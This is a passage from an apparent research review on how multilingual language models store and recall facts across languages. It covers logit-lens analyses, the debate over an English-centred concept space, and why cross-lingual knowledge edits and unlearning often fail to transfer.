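In the two next-word models, states from the middle layers often gave the result in the second row. States from somewhat later layers, just before the model produced the object, gave the result in the third row. States from the last layers carried over the answer "Paris". In these models, the last token therefore picks up the relation first, then the language, then the object. In mT5, the relation and the language appeared at about the same layers.

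Fierro and colleagues treat the state at the last token as a function, such as "give the capital, in English", that the model applies to the subject in the prompt. A function formed in an English prompt also worked on a subject that the model had read in another language. So they conclude that the model represents subjects and relations in largely the same way across languages, and that only extracting the object depends on the language.

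The evidence about subjects is indirect. Meng and colleagues and Geva, Bastings and colleagues locate the lookup of the fact at the last token of the subject, but Fierro and colleagues patched the last token of the prompt. The English function would also work if a subject's English and Spanish states differed but the same later layers could read the attribute from both.

Causal tracing gave more direct evidence about the subject's position. In EuroLLM and mT5, feed-forward layers at the subject's last token mattered for recall, and the pattern was very similar across languages. XGLM had no such early site. However, one layer can hold many associations, so two languages may recall a fact through the same layer without using the same stored association.

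Late feed-forward layers also played a larger role in these models than in English-only ones. In XGLM and EuroLLM, they often produced the object before any attention layer did for most languages, whereas attention layers mostly produced it for English. The language-specific step therefore relies partly on feed-forward layers, which researchers often interpret as a memory, so these models could store some language-specific associations late in the network.

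### The layers where the language changes

Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Multilinguality*, used the logit lens to track the answer in English and in the language of the question. Their dataset has 2,619 facts in 17 languages. They tested a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, trained on text that was 89.7% English, and a 560-million-parameter BLOOM model, trained on text that was 31.3% English.

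They also compared hidden states at the end of prompts in different languages. Some pairs of prompts concerned the same fact, some the same relation with different subjects, and some different relations. When the similarity falls for one kind of pair but not another, the model has started to process whatever distinguishes the two kinds.

| Change in the hidden states | Llama 2 | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|
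| Prompts about different relations become less similar | Layer 9 | Layer 9 |
| Prompts about different subjects become less similar, and the right answer moves up the ranking | Layer 12 | Layer 15 |
| The English answer moves back down while the answer in the question's language keeps rising | Layer 28 | Layer 19 |

Between the second and third changes, the model's representations of prompts about the same fact stayed similar across languages, even for distant pairs such as English and Arabic. Their cosine similarity peaked at about 0.8. Wang and colleagues call these layers a concept space, in which the model has the object but has not yet converted it into the language of the answer.

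High similarity can have trivial causes, so the comparison between kinds of pairs matters. Every prompt ended with a translation of "The answer is:", and Llama 2 usually gives the colon its own token, so the states started out similar whatever the question. But the shared colon can't explain why prompts about the same fact stayed similar after prompts about different facts had diverged.

### Errors before and after the concept space

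If languages share the middle layers, a model could still answer correctly in English and wrongly in Chinese because of an error in the layers before or after them. Wang and colleagues found errors in the layers after them. When Llama 2 answered the Chinese question about Canada's capital, "Ottawa" was the leading English candidate in the middle layers, but the final answer was the Chinese name for Toronto. On average, when the model answered wrongly, the correct answer still rose in the ranking through the middle layers, and the wrong one overtook it near the end.

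They tried to repair this by skipping most of the last layers. For each language, they fitted a linear map from a late hidden state (layer 30 in Llama 2 and layer 21 in BLOOM) to the final one, using 25 correctly answered examples per relation. Average accuracy rose from 71.47% to 76.08% in Llama 2 and from 43.24% to 51.67% in BLOOM. Errors fell by a net amount of about 16% and 15%, so most remained. Some of these may be conversion failures that a linear map can't repair, but others probably arose in earlier layers.

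In another test, they took the lens's top token at the same layers and translated it into the target language. Accuracy was only 13.93% in Llama 2 and 15.68% in BLOOM, so the top token should not be treated as a finished answer. These results do not show that the concept space lacks the answer, because the change of language had already begun before those layers and a token may be only part of a word.

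Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, measured how often each stage fails in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. They used 2,862 prompts about ten relations in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. The model answered 21.3% of its multilingual questions correctly. In 21.7% of the errors, the correct English answer reached the top of the ranking around layer 21. In the other 78.3%, it never did.

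Lu and colleagues then designed an intervention for each kind of failure:

- **Conversion.** Asked explicitly to translate the answers, the model managed 56.1%, so it often knew the words it had failed to write. Lu and colleagues averaged the hidden states from translation prompts, subtracted the average from recall prompts, and added the difference at layer 21. When the English answer was correct, the final answer was now also correct 67.74% of the time, up from 39.56%.
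- **Recall.** In English prompts, the word for the relation, such as "religion", was the top word at layer 16 in 43.30% of cases, but in the other languages in only 32.65%. Lu and colleagues took the average state from prompts that included five worked examples and added it at layer 3. This made both the relation and the correct English answer appear more often.

The two interventions together raised accuracy by 19.04 points on average and by 37.6 points in the language with the lowest initial accuracy. Fine-tuning and putting five examples in the prompt each did better overall. The results come from a single small model.

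Each intervention adds the same vector for every fact and every language. One vector can't contain the answers to hundreds of different questions, so the model must already have stored the facts it could now recall. The rise in correct English answers suggests that the Japanese or Korean question now used the same association as the English question, but it could also have used a separate Japanese or Korean association whose output resembles the English one.

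The English stage may not be the only route to a correct answer. The reported percentages imply that the correct English answer ranked first in only about half of the cases that Llama 3.2 got right. This estimate is rough because the conversion rate comes from a test subset and the error shares from the full set. In the other cases, the model may have gone through states that the lens decodes poorly, or directly from the question to an answer in the same language.

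### Is the concept space English?

Researchers disagree about what languages share in a model's middle layers. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) presents the debate as whether the concept space is language-agnostic or language-specific, and describes one line of work that centres this space on the main training language.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue that multilingual models' representation space is centred on English. They had four models write sentences in other languages and used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared before the word itself. For Mandarin, this happened for 71% of words in Gemma 2, 69% in Mixtral, 55% in Llama 3.1 and 41% in Aya 23, the most multilingual of the four. It happened mostly for nouns and verbs, and in Aya and Llama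 it was much less common for grammatical words.

Schut and colleagues also steered the models towards a topic by adding a vector to the hidden states, for example the state for "love" minus the state for "hate". Vectors made from English text worked better than vectors made from text in the language the model was writing. They reason that in a neutral space, vectors from all languages should work about equally well. But models trained mostly on English may represent English topics more cleanly, in which case the English vectors might just be better estimates of a neutral concept.

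BLOOM's concept space looks less English than Llama 2's. Wang and colleagues identified the language of the top ten words at each layer. In the middle and upper layers, Llama 2's words were mostly English whatever the language of the question, while BLOOM's came from a mixture of languages written in the Latin alphabet, including English, French, Spanish and German. They conclude that a multilingual model has its own concept space, which need not match any one language.

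The answer also depends on the method used. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compared methods on the same hidden states, in up to 12 models and 27 languages. One method, which doesn't use the output vocabulary, fits a cluster to each language's hidden states at each layer, then finds the cluster closest to a new state. In open-ended prompts, the raw logit lens assigned much more probability to English than the clusters or the tuned lens did. The gap was largest in moderately multilingual models such as Llama 3.1. In the most multilingual models, such as Apertus, both the raw logit lens and the clusters found little English.

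A hidden state with no English component can still decode as English. For example, let m be the direction for the concept of water, and let e and f be the directions for English and French, all perpendicular to each other and of length 1. Let the rows of the output matrix be m + 0.3e for "water" and 0.8m + 0.6f for "eau". A hidden state of 5m, which contains only the concept, scores 5 for "water" and 4 for "eau", so the lens gives "water" 73% of the probability that the two words share. If a late layer adds 3f, the score for "eau" rises to 5.8 and exceeds the score for "water". The model would then appear to switch from English to French, although the state never had a component along e.

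This example does not prove that the English signal is an artefact. Bayazit and colleagues also used a controlled translation task where English was neither the source nor the target, and Llama 2 still gave English words relatively high probability. The signal was weaker in Aya and weaker again in Apertus. The evidence fits a concept space that leans towards the main training language, to a degree that varies by model and that the raw logit lens tends to overstate.

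The dispute has limited bearing on storage, because if Hindi and Japanese questions pass through the same state, they share it whether or not it decodes as English. Schut and colleagues themselves report evidence of such sharing. When they blended the states for the same fact in two languages, the model generally still gave the right capital, and mainly the language of the answer changed.

### Changing the fact in one language

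In an early search for storage shared across languages, Chen, Cao and colleagues (*Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, 2023) estimated how much each neuron in the older models m-BERT and m-GPT contributed to a fact in English and in Chinese. They called the neurons that mattered in both languages "language-independent knowledge neurons".

Chen and colleagues suppressed or boosted the neurons shared by English and Chinese, then measured the ratio of the effect on the fact to the effect on an unrelated fact. For Chinese facts in m-BERT, the ratio was 7.2 for the shared neurons and 2.3 for neurons identified in the other language. For English facts, the shared neurons had only a small advantage, 2.4 against 2.1, and changing the two languages' neurons in turn gave a higher ratio of 3.8. The results support some overlap between languages but not a single store. Chen and colleagues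 also found sets of neurons that could stand in for each other on one fact, even in models trained on one language, so a model may store a fact redundantly even within a single language.

Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024), in *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, edited facts in language models to measure how much languages share them. Suppose an edit made in English gives Alan Turing a false birthplace. If the model then gives the same false birthplace when prompted in Hebrew, the edit has changed something that both languages use. If the Hebrew answer does not change, that suggests the two languages use separate copies of the fact.

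Their dataset, CLIKE, has about 35,000 facts from Wikidata in 13 languages and seven scripts, with three phrasings of each relation in every language. The main comparison covers four models with 7 billion parameters: BLOOM, the Chinese-English Qwen, and the mainly English Llama 2 and Mistral. For each language, Ifergan and colleagues chose 500 facts that the model knew, replaced each fact's object with a false one using MEMIT, ROME or fine-tuning, and then asked the model about each fact in all 13 languages. Results from the three methods had a correlation of 0.87, and the main figures come from MEMIT.

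The models answered 42.5% of the facts in at least one language, but only 27.6% in their best language and 11.8% in the average language. Perfect sharing would therefore raise accuracy in the best language by about half. (The abstract gives an increase of "up to 150%", which seems to be the ratio of the two scores, since 42.5 is about 1.5 times 27.6.)

Models agreed across languages more often than edits carried over:

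| Comparison | Facts known in one language and also in the other | Edits that carried over |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, languages with different scripts | 36% | 8.4% |
| Mistral, languages with the same script | 54.7% | 37.6% |

Depending on the model, a fact was known in an average of 1.91 to 2.77 languages, while an edit took effect in an average of 1.53 to 1.96. As Ifergan and colleagues define the measure, the second count includes the edited language, so the average edit reached less than one other language.

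Script was the strongest predictor of whether an edit made in one language carried over to another. English, French, Italian and Spanish shared many edits, as did Russian, Ukrainian and Bulgarian. Chinese, Japanese, Hebrew and Arabic often gave the same answers in three of the four models but shared few edits. The Cyrillic-script languages agreed with the Latin-script languages more than with each other, yet shared more edits with each other. Two languages can therefore give the same answers without using the same stored fact.

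Edits sometimes carried over between languages written in different scripts. In BLOOM, 28% of edits made in Italian also took effect in Hindi. However, extra training in a second language did little to make the languages share stored facts. In a version of Mistral trained further in Hebrew and English, most edits took effect in the language in which they were made, but only 10% of Hebrew edits carried over to English and 6% of English edits to Hebrew. Both rates were below 2% before the extra training.

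### What a failed or successful edit proves

Editing tests storage more directly than these other methods, but its results depend partly on how an edit works. The figures for languages with the same script may be too high. Names are often spelled the same in English, French and Italian, and an edit tied to those shared tokens could carry over even if the languages stored the original fact separately.

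The figures for languages with different scripts may understate how much they share. An edit picks a change vector that makes the model write a particular word in the edited language. For the edit to count as working in Hebrew, the late layers must turn that change into the right Hebrew word, and they sometimes fail to do this even for a fact that the model holds in its middle layers. A model that lost the old Hebrew answer without producing the new one would also count as a failure to share. The edit's key may include the edited language, in which case the edit can fail in Hebrew even if both languages use the same association.

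Ifergan and colleagues note that their methods act mainly on the middle layers and that other ways of changing the answer might spread differently. Even so, the whole pattern is hard to explain by conversion failures. Russian and Bulgarian would also need conversion, at least where their words differ, yet they shared more edits with each other than with the Latin-script languages, despite agreeing less often.

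Experiments that edit a model's weights find both shared and language-specific storage. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026), removing a part of the weights that several languages had in common made the model forget in all of them, while removing a part specific to one language mainly affected that language. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) makes the stronger claim that facts are stored mainly in a shared space, because unlearning in one language caused some forgetting in others. That forgetting is evidence of some sharing, but it would also happen if each language relied on both a common part and a part of its own.

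### One path can serve several copies

The evidence for sharing across languages is strongest for the relation and for the middle layers, where the object first appears. The final conversion into words depends on the language. It is least clear whether languages share the lookup that connects the subject to the object, because the logit-lens and patching studies mostly examined the end of the prompt, after that lookup had begun. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) similarly summarizes the wider literature as showing a mixture of shared and language-specific processing, with the open question being when sharing occurs.

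A shared middle stage is compatible with separate storage, even when the match between languages is perfect. Let k_en and k_hi be the keys that the English and Hindi names of Paris produce, perpendicular and of length 1, and let u be a language-neutral value that stands for France. A memory with two entries,

W = u k_enᵀ + u k_hiᵀ,

returns u for either key. From that layer on, the two questions have the same state. The logit lens would read the same word in both runs, the cosine similarity would be 1, and patching one state into the other would change nothing. But an edit that adds d k_enᵀ to W changes the English value to u + d and leaves the Hindi value at u. The model has one path after the lookup and two copies of the fact.

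A matrix can map any two keys to independently chosen values unless one key is a multiple of the other. The keys could therefore lead to separate entries without being perpendicular, even at a similarity of 0.8, the peak that Wang and colleagues measured at the end of the prompt.

Conversely, a model could store the fact once and still answer differently in English and Hindi because its late layers convert the object correctly for English but not for Hindi, as happened with Ottawa in Llama 2. Editing that single record would change the state in the middle layers for both languages, but a test that scores only final answers might miss the change in Hindi.

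Combining the methods would help distinguish these cases. After an edit in English, an experimenter could ask the question in Hindi and examine the middle layers as well as the answer. If the middle layers still decode to the old object, the edit has not reached the association that the Hindi question uses. If they decode to the new object but the final answer is wrong, the two languages share the edited association and the error occurs in the conversion. Patching the middle state into an English prompt about a different subject would check the result without relying on the logit lens.

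## Why does an edit made in one language often fail in others?

Ifergan and colleagues found that edits made in one language often left the answer unchanged in languages with a different script. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, repeated the test on a newer model and tried to explain the failure from the formulas behind the editing methods. They used AlphaEdit to write false facts into Llama 3.1 8B, taking the facts from CounterFact, the dataset that Meng and colleagues built to test ROME. They made the edits in English and then asked about each fact in five languages.

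Their main score is the share of facts for which the edited model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. They also measured the average shift, which is how much the edit raised the log of the ratio of the new answer's probability to the old one's.

| Tested language | New answer more probable than old, after an English edit | Average shift, English edit | Average shift, edit in the tested language |
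|---|---|---|---|
| English | 96.99% | 7.86 | 7.86 |
| German | 89.61% | 4.63 | 2.08 |
| Hindi | 58.74% | 0.29 | 0.82 |
| Urdu | 54.08% | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| Chinese | 57.86% | 0.16 | 1.19 |

The percentages for Hindi, Urdu and Chinese can overstate how well the edits worked, because the test is lenient. A model that picked between the two answers at random would score 50%, and a model that knows a fact poorly in Hindi may prefer the false answer even before the edit. The shifts are more informative. A shift of 7.86 multiplies the ratio between the two probabilities by about 2,600, and a shift of 0.29 multiplies it by about 1.3.

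The last column shows that some of the shortfall occurs even when the edit is made in the language being tested. Edits made in Hindi moved the Hindi answers by only 0.82, so the editor works poorly in Hindi to begin with, and English edits moved them by about a third as much. In German, English edits worked better than German ones, possibly because Verma and colleagues chose which layers to edit by testing English edits.

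Banerjee, Halder and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Boundaries*, used a stricter test on older models, counting an edit as successful only if the new answer appeared in the model's output. They applied ROME to TowerInstruct, a multilingual model with 7 billion parameters. When they tested the model in German, 83% of edits made in German succeeded, but only 48% of edits made in English did. French, Spanish and Italian showed similar drops, from 82–87% to 45–51%. For Tamil and Kannada, they used models specialised in those languages. At most 1% of English edits succeeded, while edits made in Tamil and Kannada reached 48% and 21% at best, respectively.

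The size of the failure also depends on the model and the editor. In Gemma 3 4B, AlphaEdit's English edits shifted the Hindi answers by 8.64 and the Urdu answers by 9.85, compared with 13.81 for the English answers. But AlphaEdit may not be acting on individual facts in this model, because its Urdu edits shifted the English answers by 12.79 and the Urdu answers by only 1.91. In Llama, moving AlphaEdit from layers 16–20 to layers 20–24 cut its English score from 97% to 53%.

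### Grammar or script?

Verma and colleagues attribute the differences between languages to typological distance, or how much the languages differ in structure. They measured the propagation α, the fraction of an edit's change vector that appears at another key. For ROME edits made in English, α peaked at about 0.4 in German, near layer 12, and stayed below 0.08 in Hindi and Urdu at every layer. Chinese fell in between. They suggest that edits transfer better to Chinese than to Hindi because Chinese, like English, puts the verb before the object, while Hindi and Urdu put the verb at the end.

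The order of the verb and object is a doubtful explanation, because ROME computes its key at the last token of the subject's name, after a few short pieces of unrelated text. A next-word model has not read the verb or the object at that point, so their order can't affect the key directly, although the tokens of the name can.

Hindi and Urdu offer a better test because they share their grammar and much of their everyday vocabulary but use different scripts. When Verma and colleagues used ROME to edit Llama in Hindi, the Hindi answers shifted by 0.73 and the Urdu answers by 0.07. Edits in Urdu shifted the Urdu answers by 1.12 and the Hindi answers by 0.08. This weak transfer suggests that grammar is not the main influence. It also fits Ifergan and colleagues' finding that script was the best predictor of transfer, and Gaber and colleagues' finding that shared tokens help when they mean the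 same thing in both languages.

AlphaEdit's results were less clear. Its Hindi edits shifted the Urdu answers almost as much as the Hindi ones (0.71 against 0.82), but they also shifted the Chinese answers by 0.40.

### Two parts of the gap

An edit made in English can fail in Hindi because too little of it appears at the Hindi key, or because the part that does appear points in the wrong direction. Verma and colleagues distinguish these two causes with a short derivation.

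Let d₁ be the change vector that the English edit writes, and d₂ the change vector that an edit of the same fact in Hindi would have written. After the English edit, the output at the Hindi key changes by αd₁. The gap between the two edits at that key is therefore

g = d₂ − αd₁.

Now split d₂ into a part along d₁ and a part perpendicular to it:

d₂ = γd₁ + d₂⊥, where γ = (d₂ · d₁) / ‖d₁‖².

Substituting this gives g = (γ − α)d₁ + d₂⊥. The two parts are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras

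‖g‖² / ‖d₁‖² = (γ − α)² + ‖d₂⊥‖² / ‖d₁‖².

A larger α can shrink the term (γ − α)², but the English edit cannot shrink the perpendicular term, because ROME adds only multiples of d₁ to the output, regardless of the key. MEMIT and AlphaEdit edit many facts together, but they can add only mixtures of their English change vectors. AlphaEdit's extra step to protect other facts changes which keys trigger the edit, but not which vectors it can add.

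Verma and colleagues measured these quantities for ROME at layer 20 of Llama. For Hindi, α averaged 0.025, γ averaged 0.231, and the perpendicular part was 0.901 times as long as d₁. If we draw d₁ as the arrow (1, 0), the Hindi edit would write (0.231, 0.901), but the English edit adds only (0.025, 0) at the Hindi key. The gap is (0.206, 0.901), which has a length of

√(0.206² + 0.901²) ≈ 0.92.

This calculation uses averages, so it is only a rough guide to any single fact. With no edit, the gap would be 0.93, the full length of the Hindi change vector. The English edit would reduce it only to 0.90, even if α had its best possible value, γ.

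Editing many facts together adds another problem. MEMIT edited 50 facts at a time, so a Hindi question about one fact could also trigger the edits meant for the other 49. Verma and colleagues found that the combined strength of these unwanted matches was 4 to 5 times that of the right ones for German, and 8 to 20 times for Hindi and Urdu. With 50 facts, the ratio would be 7 if a question triggered each wrong edit as strongly as the right one. By this calculation, a Hindi question triggers the edit for an unrelated fact at least as strongly as the edit for its own fact.

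### Making the keys more alike

If the keys are too different, a developer could train the model to make them more similar before editing. Verma and colleagues did this with up to 2,000 facts stated in several languages. For each fact i in a batch, they took the hidden states h at the last token of the subject in two languages and minimised

−log [ exp(sim(h₁ⁱ, h₂ⁱ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(h₁ⁱ, h₂ʲ)/τ) ],

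where sim is cosine similarity and τ is a constant, set to 0.07. The loss is low when the English state for a fact is closer to the Hindi state for the same fact than to the Hindi states for the other facts in the batch. They trained layers 16 to 25 and added ordinary next-word training on Wikipedia text to preserve the model's general abilities.

The training raised α enormously. In Hindi it went from 0.025 to 0.618. But γ only rose to 0.261, and the perpendicular part grew to 0.952. The English edit now adds (0.618, 0) at the Hindi key, where a Hindi edit would write (0.261, 0.952). The gap is

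√((0.261 − 0.618)² + 0.952²) ≈ 1.02,

which is larger than before the training and slightly larger than the gap with no edit at all, 0.99. The edit now overshoots along d₁ and still adds nothing in the perpendicular direction.

The same calculation for the other languages gives the gaps below. Each score is the share of facts for which the new answer became more probable than the old one after a ROME edit in English.

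| Tested language | α, before → after | Calculated gap, before → after | Score, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.212 → 0.858 | 0.95 → 0.94 | 72.62% → 61.17% |
| Hindi | 0.025 → 0.618 | 0.92 → 1.02 | 49.61% → 50.19% |
| Urdu | 0.015 → 0.517 | 0.90 → 0.99 | 46.70% → 59.22% |
| Chinese | 0.086 → 0.579 | 0.99 → 1.00 | 33.59% → 39.51% |

The gap and the score moved in the same direction in all four languages, but a smaller gap should go with a higher score if the gap determined success. The gap shrank slightly in German, where the score fell, and grew in the other three, where the score rose, although the Hindi score rose only a tiny amount. The gain in Urdu may not come from better transfer. The average shift there after training was only 0.06, so the training may have changed which answer the model preferred before the edit.

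Other editors benefited even less. AlphaEdit, which had been the most successful editor in Llama, scored 6 to 7 points lower in Hindi, Urdu and Chinese after the training. In Gemma, ROME got worse in 14 of the 15 combinations of language and layer that Verma and colleagues tried, though MEMIT improved in most.

The training also damaged the models. On XNLI, a test that asks whether one sentence follows from another, Llama lost 4 to 8 points in every language. Its scores were already low. In Urdu it fell from 45% to 37%, when guessing among the three answers would give about 33%. Longer training did more damage. By the fifth pass over the data, Gemma's perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token) had risen from about 15 to nearly 300 on Urdu text.

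### Does the mismatch explain the failure?

Verma and colleagues conclude that the perpendicular part is the main obstacle. They tested this in several ways.

One concern is that the mismatch was measured at the wrong layer. Choosing whichever of seven layers had the smallest perpendicular part, separately for each of 82 facts and each language, reduced that part from 0.86–0.93 at layer 20 to 0.77–0.80. The real improvement is probably smaller, because the smallest of seven values is partly low by chance. The best layer for Hindi ranged from 4 to 24, so no single layer would remove the mismatch.

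A developer could also try to calculate the Hindi change vector from the English one. Verma and colleagues trained three kinds of predictor for this, and at layer 20 the best explained 3.6% of the variation in the German vectors and 1.2% in the Hindi ones. They also prove that no correction based on the English change vector alone can do better than this kind of prediction allows, though the proof does not cover corrections that also use the keys or the translated question. Their predictors used compressed vectors of at most 100 numbers each, so a better predictor might explain more. A developer who can translate the question and the new answer doesn't need a prediction, because the editor can search for the Hindi vector directly.

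The gap is only weakly linked to actual failures. Verma and colleagues measured failure as how much more editing in the tested language helped than editing in English. The rank correlation between this measure and the size of the gap was between 0.11 and 0.22, depending on the language, so the gap accounts for at most about 5% of the variation in how the facts rank on failure.

Their own approximation would lead us to expect only a weak link between the length of the gap g and the benefit lost by editing in English. To first order, that loss is u · g, where u is the direction in which a change at the edited layer most improves the prediction of the Hindi answer. A long gap can therefore cause almost no loss if it is nearly perpendicular to u, and because the vectors at this point in Llama have 4,096 dimensions, many directions are.

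For 21 facts, Verma and colleagues computed the change vector for one English statement of the edited fact and compared it with the change vectors for other ways of expressing the same fact in English.

| Other form of the fact | γ | Perpendicular part |
|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 0.556 | 0.718 |
| English, with subject and object swapped | 0.522 | 0.829 |
| German | 0.591 | 0.826 |
| Urdu | 0.190 | 0.920 |
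| Hindi | 0.229 | 0.941 |
| Chinese | 0.400 | 1.031 |

Rewording a sentence in English already produces a perpendicular part of 0.718, yet ROME's edits carried over to nearly all paraphrases in Meng and colleagues' test on GPT-2 XL. These results come from different models, but together they suggest that an edit can work at another key even when an edit made there would have written something quite different. Moving to a distant language adds about 0.2 to 0.3 to the large mismatch that rewording already produces, which seems to do little harm.

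Reversing the fact within English produces about as much mismatch as translating it into German, which fits the earlier finding that forward and reverse questions need separate edits. The forward and reverse vectors are still surprisingly similar (γ = 0.522), given that the reverse edit has to make a different word more probable. Part of this similarity may be common to all edits, whatever the fact. Comparing the vectors for unrelated facts would show how much.

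Another weakness is that the main measurements, the averages of α, γ and the perpendicular part for each language, come from ROME at layer 20 of Llama. English edits at that layer made the new answer more probable than the old one in only 50.8% of cases when tested in English, so the English change vector is an unreliable standard for judging the vectors of other languages. The findings also cover only ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, three closely related editors that all write a computed change into feed-forward layers.

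### Editing in both languages

The obvious remedy is to make the edit in every language that matters. Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026) tested this for Chinese and English in *CLM-Bench*. Most earlier benchmarks were translated from English ones, which tend to contain obscure Western names and few Chinese names. Their benchmark instead started from Chinese, with 1,010 facts about subjects such as Chinese literature and history. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 drafted the facts and their English versions, and human reviewers checked them.

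They edited 1,000 facts at once in Llama 3 8B, using Chinese, English or both. The table shows how accurately the model predicted the tokens of the new answer after editing with MEMIT or PMET, a related editor.

| Edited in | MEMIT, tested in Chinese | MEMIT, tested in English | PMET, tested in Chinese | PMET, tested in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 63.21% | 19.55% | 41.83% | 19.50% |
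| English | 44.42% | 75.47% | 43.15% | 19.60% |
| Both | 63.21% | 72.73% | 43.18% | 19.94% |

MEMIT's edits may have hardly carried over between English and Chinese in either direction. MEMIT scored 44.42% in Chinese after English edits, but PMET scored about 43% in Chinese and 20% in English whichever language it edited. This suggests that PMET barely changed the model and that the unedited model would score about the same. The score gives credit for each correct token, so a model can get part of a new answer right without having learned the fact.

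Editing in both languages gave about the same accuracy in each language as editing in that language alone. Accuracy fell as the number of edited facts grew, in Chinese from 94% for ten facts to 77% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. But editing in both languages also had the failures of both kinds of edit. In Mistral 7B, a mainly English model, Chinese accuracy with MEMIT was 34% after English edits but 7% after Chinese edits or edits in both languages. With AlphaEdit in Llama 3, adding Chinese edits to the English ones cut English accuracy from 65% to 20%.

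### Why the weight changes add up

Hu and colleagues also compared the weight changes that MEMIT edits made at layer 12 of Llama 3. The Chinese and English changes were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.027 to 0.042. Editing in both languages produced a change that was nearly the sum of the two, with a cosine similarity to that sum of at least 0.976. They conclude that the model stores Chinese and English knowledge in separate subspaces.

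The low similarity is weaker evidence for this than it looks. A single ROME edit has the form ΔW = d aᵀ, where a is proportional to C⁻¹k. For two such edits,

cos(ΔW₁, ΔW₂) = cos(d₁, d₂) × cos(a₁, a₂).

Verma and colleagues' averages for English and Chinese give a cosine of about 0.29 between the change vectors. If the vectors a₁ and a₂ had a cosine of 0.1, the weight changes would have a cosine of about 0.03 (0.29 × 0.1), which is in the range that Hu and colleagues found. Two weight changes can therefore be nearly perpendicular even when what they write is partly the same. MEMIT's batches are more complicated, but the same multiplication applies to each pair of edits in them.

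MEMIT finds its weight change by solving one least-squares problem for all the facts together. If the Chinese keys hardly overlap with the English keys, the problem nearly splits into two independent ones, and its solution is close to the sum of their solutions. This small overlap would make the changes add up whether the model had stored the original facts once or twice, so the additivity is also not separate evidence about storage.

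Small overlaps still matter when there are many edits. In *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints*, Sun, Qu and colleagues (2025) made 2,400 edits to each of three models, 100 at a time, covering 400 facts in each of six languages. Later edits damaged earlier ones. After editing with MEMIT, Llama 3 8B got 1.45% of the new facts correct, down from 31.15% before any editing. With AlphaEdit it got 80.34%, but AlphaEdit still scored up to about 3 points lower than it did when a separate copy of the model was edited for each language.

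Sun and colleagues' method, LangEdit, reduces this damage. Before each step, it finds the directions that the keys of all earlier edits occupy and removes those directions from the new update, so the output at the earlier keys stays almost the same. AlphaEdit uses a similar projection but calculates it only once, from ordinary text.

After editing with LangEdit, Llama 3 got 82.54% of the new facts right. Its average score on four general language tasks was 66.2, compared with 60.6 after editing with AlphaEdit and 69.3 before editing. The gain in accuracy was smaller in the other two models, at 0.4 points in Qwen 2.5 and 0.7 in GPT-J.

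LangEdit keeps edits in different languages from interfering with each other, but it does not help an edit transfer to other languages. If a developer has already edited a fact in English, LangEdit's projection keeps a later Chinese edit from changing the output at the English key. The method therefore suits developers who supply each correction in every language.

### Separate facts or separate edits?

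The experiments show that an edit in one language can change the answer there but leave it nearly unchanged in another. After such an edit, the model has an association for the new fact that works only in the edited language. This doesn't show that the model had stored the old fact separately in each language, and Verma and colleagues say their results do not rule out shared representations.

Change vectors are a poor guide to whether edits in two languages have the same new value, because each one (d = v* − Wk) also depends on the old value, Wk. Suppose the English and Hindi edits both have the new value (2, 2), but the layer previously returned (2, 0) for the English key and (0, 2) for the Hindi key. The English change vector is then (0, 2) and the Hindi one is (2, 0), so they are perpendicular even though both edits end at the same output.

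The search for the new value also makes the English and Hindi edits differ. Many values would make the model produce the right word, which is English in the English edit and Hindi in the Hindi edit, so part of each change vector may act directly on words in one language instead of on the object they name. If the later layers can convert a shared object into Hindi, as the logit-lens studies suggest for some facts, an English change vector could work in Hindi despite the mismatch.

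The low values of α are better evidence for separate storage. They show that the English and Hindi names of a subject produce keys with little overlap, and a matrix can easily hold separate entries for such keys. But α measures overlap in the directions ROME favours, which are rare in ordinary text, and these may not include the directions the languages share.

An edit also adds to the weights without removing what was there. Suppose a model stores the capital of France once, in an early layer used for both English and Hindi. An English edit in layers 16 to 20 could add a vector that outweighs the old answer whenever the English name of France appears. The Hindi question would not trigger that addition, so the model would still return the old answer from the shared record. The test would give the same result if the model had a separate record for each language. This is a real possibility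 because Hase and colleagues found that edits work in layers away from where the facts seem to be stored.

A simple experiment would show whether the problem lies in the keys or in what the editor writes. The experimenter would find the change vector in English but write it at the Hindi key, using

ΔW = d₁ k₂ᵀC⁻¹ / (k₂ᵀC⁻¹k₂).

If the model then gave the new answer in Hindi, the English change vector would be enough and only the keys would differ. If it kept the old answer or switched to the English word, the editor would have to write something specific to Hindi. Verma and colleagues came close to this test by training the keys to be more alike, but that training also changed the rest of the model. Researchers do not seem to have published the simpler test.

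To find out whether a model stored a fact once or separately for English and Hindi, an experimenter would have to remove the association through its English form, without writing a new one over it, and check whether the Hindi answer disappears too.

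## Does deleting a fact in one language delete it in the others?

Unlearning comes close to deleting a fact, because it trains a model to stop giving an answer without teaching it a false one. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) ran the most controlled test of this across languages in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*. They taught models invented facts in one language, trained them to unlearn a few of those facts in another, and asked about the facts in a third. Deletion often spread between languages, but very unevenly, and the models seemed to keep many of the facts they no longer gave as answers.

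### Three languages in one experiment

The facts come from TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), a benchmark with 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors. Xiang and colleagues translated it from English into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They chose these languages to separate the effects of script and language family. German shares both with English, Turkish shares only the script, Russian shares only the family, and Chinese shares neither.

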